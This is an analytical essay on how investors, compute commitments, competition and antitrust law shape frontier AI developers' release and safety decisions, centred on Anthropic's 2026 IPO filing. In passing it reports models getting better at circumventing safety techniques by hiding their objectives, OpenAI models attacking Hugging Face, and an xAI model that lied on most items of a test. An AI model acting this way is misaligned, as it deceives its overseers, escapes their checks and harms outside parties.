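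Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most big institutions would invest across the AI industry instead of choosing one company, so many of Anthropic's shareholders may be in this position. But a fund would have to learn about the risk before the launch, and $25 million is very little to an institution that manages trillions.

### Why Anthropic's S-1 lists so many dangers

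US law requires an S-1 to describe the main risks of buying the shares. If the S-1 contains an important falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $53 because investors learned of a danger that the S-1 had concealed, the buyers could claim damages of up to $30 a share, or about $29 billion. They would have to show that their shares came from the offering, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

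This threat explains much of the wording in the 94 pages of risk factors. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter because US courts have let investors sue companies that described a danger as merely possible after it had already happened. In 2021 an appeals court allowed such a case against Alphabet over a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+.

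According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company said its ability to measure whether the models behave as intended "may decline as a result."

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic updated its filing a week after the first version to say it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The filing process therefore gave outsiders new and fairly specific information about safety.

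But securities law lets companies take risks as long as they disclose them. Anthropic can describe a model's dangers accurately in its S-1 and release the model the next day. The warnings also protect Anthropic, because investors who have read them will find it harder to claim they were misled. The S-1 could still slow a release indirectly if customers or regulators acted on what it disclosed.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, so that it sounds like a normal company. If so, Anthropic's managers presumably thought this willingness would put investors off.

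### Have investors asked for caution or speed?

Shareholders have voted on limiting the use of an AI product at least once. In 2019, some Amazon investors proposed that the company stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the technology did not threaten civil rights. The proposal received only 2.4% of the votes. Amazon suspended sales to the police a year later, during nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd rather than after pressure from investors.

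Milder shareholder proposals have won more support. In 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple backed a request for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal still failed, and the report would not have delayed any releases.

Lawsuits can also discourage delay. In 2024 Apple advertised an AI upgrade to its assistant, Siri, then postponed it in March 2025. Shareholders sued that June, alleging that Apple had misled them about when the upgrade would be ready. The complaint concerned Apple's promise rather than the delay itself, so a company can protect itself by promising less. But once it has announced a date, delaying release for more tests carries a legal risk.

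Share prices also mostly suggest that investors react more to slower growth than to warnings of danger. Microsoft's shares fell by 10% in a day in January 2026, after it reported record capital spending and slightly slower growth in its cloud business. Prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after news of its slower third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. By contrast, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than it had planned to ask, despite 94 pages of dangers. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). They reached a record $123.18 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

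The high price doesn't prove that investors ignored Anthropic's warnings. The company had talked about these dangers for years, so investors had probably taken them into account already, and the shares might have sold for more without the warnings.

There is also good evidence that investors don't insist on immediate release. In May 2026 a private funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Inquisitr reports. The company was then still keeping Mythos Preview, its most capable model, from the public. Investors may have seen the model as evidence of Anthropic's technical strength, and they could expect a public version soon. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 does not seem to have deterred investors either. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Semafor that far more people wanted AI shares than could buy them, according to Stan. Altman had an interest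 in saying so, since OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027.

Investors seem to tolerate a delay of weeks or months if they think the company is still in the lead, but they have rarely asked for one.

### Could Anthropic's founders resist investors who want speed?

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. This gives directors a defense if shareholders complain about a delay, but does little to force a delay on directors who don't want one. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by a model can't sue under this law. Courts also accept almost any decision that directors made with good information and no personal stake.

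The defense matters less than it seems to, because directors of ordinary companies can also postpone a product, and judges rarely second-guess that kind of business decision.

Voting control probably matters more. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares, Class F, and Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that these will let them largely run the company for as long as they stay. Outside investors therefore can't replace them with managers who would release models faster. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a separate class. *Anthropic's S-1*, which the investment marketplace Augment published before the filing, says the trustees ultimately elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take over only after enough founders had left, and Mowshowitz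 thinks it looks more like a good general board than a body for AI safety.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written before the S-1 became public, considers who could make Anthropic postpone its next training run. It rules out the company's safety policy, customers, computing suppliers and public shareholders, and says the trust's power would depend on the details of the prospectus. If Mowshowitz has read those details correctly, the founders make the decision. They can resist investors who press for speed, but nobody can easily stop them if they want to move quickly.

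Investors can still influence the founders without outvoting them. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing and can defer part of it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the past 12 months. Delaying a release by a few weeks would hardly affect that total, but a year's delay might. Employees whose pay includes shares also lose money when the share price falls, and they can leave for a rival.

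### Why fixed bills make waiting more expensive

Under a take-or-pay commitment, a developer pays for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it, so it cannot cut that minimum payment when it sells less.

Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month in revenue and need $200 million of computing. If the developer rents computing only as needed, a month of delay costs it $300 million. If it has already promised to pay for the computing and the machines would sit idle, the same delay costs $500 million. If it can use the idle machines for research worth $150 million, the delay costs $350 million.

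Now suppose a month of testing would save the company an expected $400 million by preventing accidents. It would run the tests if it were renting or had research to do, but would release at once if the machines had to sit idle. The decision here depends on how much of the computing the delay would waste, not on the total bill, which is the same whatever the company decides about this model.

The total matters if the company might be unable to pay it. A developer close to bankruptcy may gamble on an early release because its owners have little left to lose. Loans and leases also often include a cross-default clause, which lets one creditor treat a missed payment to another as a breach of its own contract. A company that misses a $500 million payment could then face demands for many times that amount.

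Suppliers might choose not to press such demands. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models, so they would lose a lot if it failed. Microsoft is also exposed to OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future business that Microsoft had under contract at the end of 2025. A supplier in that position would probably rather renegotiate than bankrupt its customer.

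### How large are the commitments?

Tully estimated Anthropic's commitments at $630 billion, Kahn at about $750 billion and Mowshowitz at $800 billion. The estimates differ because the first version of the S-1 left the total blank and gave several overlapping figures, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains. The November 2 amendment put the total at $895.4 billion. The November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

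Some of this is firmer than the rest:

- Anthropic owes minimum payments to three cloud companies, with about $121 billion due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Zinner reports that it can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them.
- About $213.8 billion of the total comes from arrangements that Anthropic or its suppliers can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).
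- A further $150 billion to $175 billion is outside the total, because those contracts don't fix an amount in dollars.

One of the largest computing contracts is also one of the easiest to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026. Zinner reports that after initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

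OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published an S-1. Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, but CNBC reported three months later that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, $600 billion is $10 billion a month, about three times OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The change suggests that much of the larger figure was planned spending rather than binding debt.

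The cloud companies spend on a similar scale. In February 2026, Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion. But they can pay these fixed costs with income from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, so they should be under less pressure to release any one model.

### Can Anthropic afford to wait?

If Anthropic had to pay $750 billion for computing in equal amounts over ten years, it would owe $6.25 billion a month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives its third-quarter revenue as $17 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. On this simple estimate, the computing bill alone would exceed Anthropic's revenue.

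The ten years are an assumption, but the S-1 includes an actual schedule. The monthly averages below follow from the figures in the November 10 amendment.

| Period | Commitments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

The bills are slightly easier to cover in the first year than the simple estimate suggests, much harder in the next three, and easier again after that. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about 73% to cover $9.8 billion a month. That would take nine months if revenue grew by 20% a quarter, less than half its recent rate, and almost three years at 5% a quarter. According to Kahn, Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay these bills.

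Anthropic also has large cash reserves, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion before the share sale. That would pay its scheduled computing bills for about 18 months even if it lost every customer. The $81.3 billion from the share sale would extend this to about 26 months, though salaries and other costs would shorten both periods.

Delaying one model would cost far less, because customers could keep using the old ones. If a six-month delay cut revenue by 20%, revenue would fall short of the computing bill by about $1.4 billion a month, or $8 billion in total, which is 6% of the $131 billion. Anthropic could easily afford that to fix a serious fault.

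Going years without revenue growth would be much harder. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would fall about $163 billion short of the scheduled computing bills, not counting salaries. So the commitments don't force Anthropic to release any particular model by a set date, but they do require the company to keep growing, which would be difficult if it regularly released models long after its rivals.

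Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expected, EconoTimes reports. A company that plans this way should rarely need to rush out a model to pay its bills. But Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then. Its minimum purchases grew from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it still plans so cautiously.

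### What else could the computers do?

Delaying a model wastes computing capacity only if the developer has no other use for it, and in late 2026 Anthropic had plenty of other uses. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company's S-1 describes a persistent shortage, with customers wanting more computing than Anthropic can supply. If Anthropic held back a new model, it could use the capacity to serve more customers with its existing models.

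A delay that freed some long-term computing capacity would also let Anthropic drop some of its short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter. According to Rijo, the company named this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

Research can use even more of the computing that a delayed model would leave unused, since Anthropic already spends far more on computing for research than for customers. But that research would probably bring the next model forward, so the delay might slow deployment only briefly.

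Anthropic might also be able to rent out spare capacity, if its contracts allow it. SpaceXAI develops its own models and rents computing to Anthropic, so there is a market. But the most eager customers would probably be Anthropic's rivals, who could use the machines to get further ahead.

All these options depend on computing being scarce. Many of Anthropic's leases begin between 2026 and 2028. If the industry has built too much capacity by then, Anthropic will struggle to rent out spare machines while its own bills rise to $9.8 billion a month. Its fixed costs would then give it a much stronger reason to release early than they do now.

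### Must a frontier developer maximize profit?

Some AI safety advocates argue that no developer can stay at the frontier unless it puts profit first. Building a leading model costs so much that only profit-seeking investors and cloud companies can pay for it. These funders won't spend billions on a company that might withhold a finished model for the public's sake, because they could fund a less scrupulous rival instead. A cautious developer must therefore start putting profit first or lose its place to a rival that does. On this view, developers will keep their boards, trusts and safety policies only until these become expensive.

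OpenAI's history supports the argument. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. OpenAI also capped its investors' profits in 2019 but dropped the cap in 2025, when it needed far more capital.

The episode is less clear as evidence about releases, because the board accused Altman of not being candid with it and did not say it was trying to stop a model's release. The employees also had as much power as Microsoft, because the company was worth little without them. If enough of them had supported the board, the outcome could have been different.

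The argument also has weaknesses. Maximizing profit doesn't always mean releasing early, since a company can lose customers, staff and political support after an accident. A developer that earns large profits can also afford to give some of them up. And investors bought shares in Anthropic knowing that it was a public benefit corporation and that they couldn't remove its founders. That is hard to explain if they demand that it pursue only profit.

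The argument is most convincing over several years. A developer that always released a year after its rivals would struggle to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. But Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite withholding Mythos Preview from the public, so developers can still exercise some caution about individual models.

### Would caution about AI spending slow deployment?

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) described growing worry among investors about the sums going into AI around the time of Anthropic's share sale. According to Stan, the main US stock indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months on the day the shares began trading, partly because of these worries. Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned a few weeks earlier that the share sale could bring risk into the financial system.

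These investors fear losing money on data centers that nobody needs, which is different from fearing that a model will hurt somebody. If they provided less money, developers would first sign fewer leases and build less. Developers would also have more reason to sell the models they had finished, because they would need the revenue and serving a model costs much less than developing the next one. They might also spend less on safety testing, or accept customers they would once have turned away.

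Before the share sale, Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* instead predicted that pressure from public investors would make Anthropic favor lower costs over greater capability in its coding product, at least in the near term. That could delay the most expensive models, but it would make cheaper ones available to more people.

Over several years, less construction would mean less computing to train and serve new models, so they would arrive later or reach fewer users. Cheap computing after a crash might reduce even this effect. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, bankrupt companies' cables stayed in the ground, and their new owners sold capacity cheaply. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, and Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for only five years, but low prices could still help the surviving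 developers deploy more for a few years.

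## How does the race for market share change release decisions?

Anthropic can hold a model back for months, but its rivals may not wait. When a competitor was close, developers brought launches forward, cut testing from months to days and weakened written promises to wait. Some careful practices have also spread between companies, though few require delaying a model. In September 2026 the heads of four leading US developers said they favored slowing down, but an agreement between them to do so might be illegal.

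### Launches timed to a rival's

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, tested it for about six months, and released it in March 2023. It also asked forecasters how the launch would affect competition. According to the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would put less pressure on other developers to hurry, but OpenAI did not delay the release further.

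OpenAI tested GPT-4o in little more than a week and presented it on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* reported in July that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful.

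In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers were given to examine its newest models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Automation would save time without weakening the tests for known dangers, but automated tests detect only what someone has thought to look for.

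Most of this comes from unnamed employees, who may have had grievances. But in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Altman himself wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" inside the company, and GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's model. An OpenAI executive said that GPT-5.2 had been in progress for many months and that the code red was not the reason for launching it that week.

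On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at the same hour and that Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. A change that small can't have affected testing. The timing shows how closely the companies watch each other, but it doesn't show that either released an unsafe model.

OpenAI's model that day, GPT-5.3-Codex, raised a more serious question. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three cases in which developers seem to have sidestepped their own safety rules:

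- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, which under its rules should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. It conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the rule was ambiguous and covered only models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no reliable test for that ability.
- Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on February 12, 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks these policies, that its tests of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones.
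- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, on the ground that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

In each case the company released the model and explained afterwards why its rule didn't apply. Gallagher plausibly blames competition, but a company without rivals would also be tempted to interpret its own rules loosely when it had a model ready to sell.

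Companies don't always hurry when a rival is close. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed more safety tests, even though Chinese companies were publishing strong open-weight models at the time. Altman pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them. OpenAI released the model in August.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be the first to release a model like ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT then removed much of the reason for waiting. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, and explained that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had become smaller.

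Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the company's main reason, that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards and the others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new commitment, under which Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

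The new promise therefore applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting. A company with a six-month lead can spend two months on tests and still release first. If a rival catches up, the promise no longer applies. Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic believes about its lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and supported the change, gave a second reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have dangerous abilities. If a positive test result would force a ruinous pause, the people judging it have a reason to call it negative. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might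 drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He also blamed them for the race because they had not pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

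Both accounts of the promise can be true, since a company can put an escape clause in a document while its staff describe the document as binding. The change's effect on releases is less clear. In May 2025, under the old policy, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, which is the opposite of the error Karnofsky feared. In April 2026, six weeks after dropping the promise, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. But it seems to have been ahead of its rivals at the time, so that decision doesn't show what it would do if behind.

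### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, also makes its safeguards depend on competitors. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

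Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of the 90 use it instead. OpenAI's safeguards now prevent only 10 attacks but annoy as many honest customers as before. In this example, loosening the safeguards somewhat would do little extra harm.

The last condition should stop two companies from using the clause to undercut each other, since neither could go below the other. It can't stop both from weakening their safeguards nearly to the level of a third company that has no such rule. OpenAI also judges for itself how much harm the change would do, and it would gain customers by finding that the harm was small. The clause covers safeguards and doesn't mention launch dates, so OpenAI could rush its testing in response to a rival's release without invoking the clause.

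### Can competition make companies safer?

Amodei has long argued that competition can create a race to the top, in which developers try to outdo each other on safety because customers, staff or regulators reward it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives hiring as an example. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

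Written safety policies are the clearest example of a practice that spread among AI companies. OpenAI published its first one three months after Anthropic, and Google followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and 12 published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this as an example of useful cooperation.

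Governments deserve part of the credit, since Britain and South Korea organized the Seoul summit, and California, New York and the European Union have since made such policies compulsory in some form. Companies have also adopted the format of these policies more than the content, as xAI's exception for its coding model shows. According to Gallagher, Anthropic complied with California's law through a separate and much thinner document instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law's largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic earned every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

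Amodei acknowledges that his strategy has a drawback, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration, because Anthropic draws others into the race for more powerful AI as well as the race for safety, and its own standards are still far too low. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still influence its rivals to some extent. If so, a company that cared mainly about spreading good practices could release its models later and still have some influence.

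### Amodei's call to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought the race to the top was enough. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that everyone could die if progress did not slow. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

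Amodei did not propose to stop training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone, and by November it had begun.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
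- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

In the November essay he turned this into an outline for a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied within nine hours. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and in an interview released that day he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. A week before these replies, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping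 that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Others saw the call as self-interested. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they govern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that every proposal would benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead, already did much of what it wanted the law to require, and did not postpone its share sale. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, since banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government insists on it, and evaluators who earn a fifth of what a company's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there.

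A rule can benefit the leading company and still make everyone safer, so Anthropic's self-interest doesn't determine whether the plan is good. Its self-interest matters more when judging the plan's details. Compulsory tests that Anthropic already runs would add no burden for it, while a speed limit on self-improving AI could hold back the leader most. Amodei also wants companies to remain fully liable for harm even if they comply with the new law, which a company seeking protection would not normally request.

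OpenAI partly met Sacks's challenge. About two weeks after Altman's reply, it paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol two days after the cancellation. On September 29 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump had already rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up.

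### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Where Choi and colleagues' model predicts a certain race, only an enforceable promise to wait would stop it, and US antitrust law may forbid that promise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to supply less.

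Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like the kind of agreement antitrust law prohibits, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. Courts may not accept safety as an excuse. When an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court in 1978 that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, the Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

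A company that pauses on its own breaks no antitrust law, because it has made no agreement with anyone. A formal agreement among companies carries the most legal risk. Felstead also considers a scheme in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders a pause when one fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A plaintiff would use the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

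Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking an injunction and three times their losses. Their evidence is almost entirely public. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. But companies can all say they favor a slowdown without promising each other anything, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement.

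The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for cooperation on safety, partly because industries have often used safety as a pretext for suppressing competition. But many wanted the government to explain what it would allow, for example by telling companies that describe a plan in advance whether it would sue.

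Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at a specified danger level, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Until such a law exists, a developer's lawyers have good reason to advise against a joint delay. The legal risk therefore blocks the remedy that would work best against a race. Companies can still slow down alone, but that is the option they are least willing to take.

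### Is market share the real motive?

Companies may race to keep their researchers as well as to win customers. Leading researchers want to work with the best models, so a developer that falls behind may lose them, and replacing them is expensive. Felstead's 2025 paper cites a report that Meta offered one Apple engineer more than $200 million. This motive is partly commercial, since staff build the products. But staff can also slow a company down by resigning over safety, as Coxon did.

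Some leaders think delay leads to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he feels the urgency personally. Others may just like to win. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) says cutthroat competition is "hard-coded into tech executives" and reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join a collective slowdown.

The most important noncommercial motive for hurrying is probably the fear that a worse developer will win. Suppose three companies each think their own most powerful AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that either rival's has a 15% chance. Each will conclude that it should beat the other two, even if it earns nothing by doing so. All three will therefore hurry, although at most one can be right that it is the safest.

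The motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict. Competition for customers' attention can explain why a company would move a launch by 15 minutes, but fear that a worse developer will get ahead can't. Profit alone does not easily explain why Anthropic did not release Claude in 2022, or why it refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. Anthropic's refusal still helped it commercially, as its app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

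Market share seems to matter most for exact launch dates and for how long a finished model stays in testing. The other motives probably matter more in the broader decision to stay at the frontier, at least at Anthropic. Removing the profit from early releases would therefore weaken the race without ending it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead becomes more valuable once a developer's models help to build their successors. Suppose two companies each do one unit of research a month, and one is two months ahead. The leader finishes a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, so it does three more units of work in the two months before its rival has an equally good model. If the next model makes research three times as fast as at the start, the gap grows to six units, three times the original gap, although the rival is still only two months behind.

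This makes a delay in internal deployment more damaging. Two months of extra testing before staff could use the new model would erase the leader's advantage and put a company that was already behind even further back.

The effect on public release is less clear. A developer with scarce computing power may prefer to use its best model for research and sell an older one, which also keeps rivals from studying the new one. But it needs revenue to pay for the research. Stronger competition could therefore make companies release models to their own staff sooner and to the public later, and public launch dates would then be a less reliable measure of the race's speed.

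Internal use also makes a joint slowdown harder to maintain, since a company could cheat by using a model without releasing it. Felstead reports that Anthropic said in 2026 it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Verifying that would require someone to see how each company uses its own models, which customers can't do.

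## Which commercial incentives would a nationalized program lose?

Antitrust law may stop companies from agreeing to delay their models, but a government that controlled all the companies could order a delay. The officials in charge would have different incentives from the managers they replaced, and how different depends on the form of control. Full government ownership would remove or replace most commercial incentives, while the passive shareholding that President Trump has discussed would leave them all in place.

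### Four forms of government control

- Under full ownership, the government buys or seizes a developer, or starts its own, and federal employees train and deploy the models.
- In a contractor-run program, the government owns the project and pays private companies to do the work, as it does at its nuclear weapons laboratories.
- Under compulsory direction, developers stay private but must obey official orders about what to build, whom to serve or when to release.
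- With a share of the equity, the government becomes one of a developer's owners. Its power then depends on whether its shares carry votes.

In a nationalized program, government officials rather than company managers decide on deployment. Full government ownership and contractor-run programs always fit that definition. Compulsory direction fits if the government's orders cover releases, and a government shareholding fits if it carries enough votes to control deployment.

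The US government came close to compulsory direction in June 2026 without owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that the commerce secretary reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. The order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 that month was the first US export control on an AI model.

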